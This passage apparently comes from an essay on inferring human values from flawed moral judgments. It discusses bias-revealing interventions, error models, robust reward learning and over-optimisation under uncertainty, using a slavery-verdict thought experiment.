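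Changing the conditions can reveal some biases that observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, such as two slot machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time. A player who mistakes half of all losses for wins will think the machines pay out 90% and 70% of the time. An unbiased player whose machines really pay out that often would behave identically, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two players apart.

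The observer can do better by forcing a machine to lose many times in a row. An unbiased player stops playing it, while a player with a strong confirmation bias discounts the losses and keeps playing. This test works for biases that depend on what the player already believes, but it can fail for a constant bias. A moral version would be more limited, because an experimenter can't make an act turn out to be wrong. The closest equivalent is to correct a judge's factual beliefs and ask again, as in Tom's case.

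If people's errors shrink over time, a system can learn from how they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who is still finding out which films they like. If we assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices approaches zero, a system can do well by copying their latest choice, but it can't work out how much they like everything else. If we assume that their choices approach the Boltzmann model, it can learn this as well. A system learning from moral judgments could likewise give more weight to recent ones. But people find out whether they like a film by watching it, and it is less clear what would correct a moral mistake.

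Keeping several error models protects a learner from relying too much on one. The two explanations of why 10% of people condemn slavery illustrate this. If nine of ten judges approve of slavery, a learner that assumes with certainty that people judge well will put the odds that slavery is not wrong at 43 million to 1. If it gives equal weight to the possibility that people are too lenient, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. After a hundred verdicts with the same split, they are almost exactly even.

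More verdicts would not move the odds further, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The designers' initial opinion of people's judgment therefore decides the result. If the designers had thought good judges three times as likely as lenient ones, the learner would have settled at 3 to 1 for "not wrong". A learner that remains unsure about slavery is still much less dangerous than one that is certain slavery is acceptable.

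*Widening the uncertainty* means giving the verdicts less influence, or choosing actions that would be tolerable under many hypotheses. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes the second approach, keeping every set of values that fits the data and choosing actions that are robust across them. But if the learner keeps every set of values that fits the data under *some* planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that any action could be disastrous, so designers first have to rule out the stranger possibilities.

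Caution matters more when a system acts on what it has learned, because it will search for the options that score highest, and some score highly only because its model is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests penalising options whose estimated value is less trustworthy. But the learner's confidence is a poor guide to which estimates to trust, because a learner with the wrong error model can be most confident in a mistaken judgment, such as that slavery is permissible.

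Suppose a learner has to decide whether to help return someone who has escaped from slavery. Its designers judge that helping when slavery is wrong would be ten times as bad as refusing when slavery is acceptable. The learner should then refuse unless it puts the odds that slavery is acceptable above 10 to 1, so it would refuse even at 3 to 1. It can't safely take the factor of ten from the society's verdicts, because people who approve of slavery may also underestimate how bad it would be to return someone to it.
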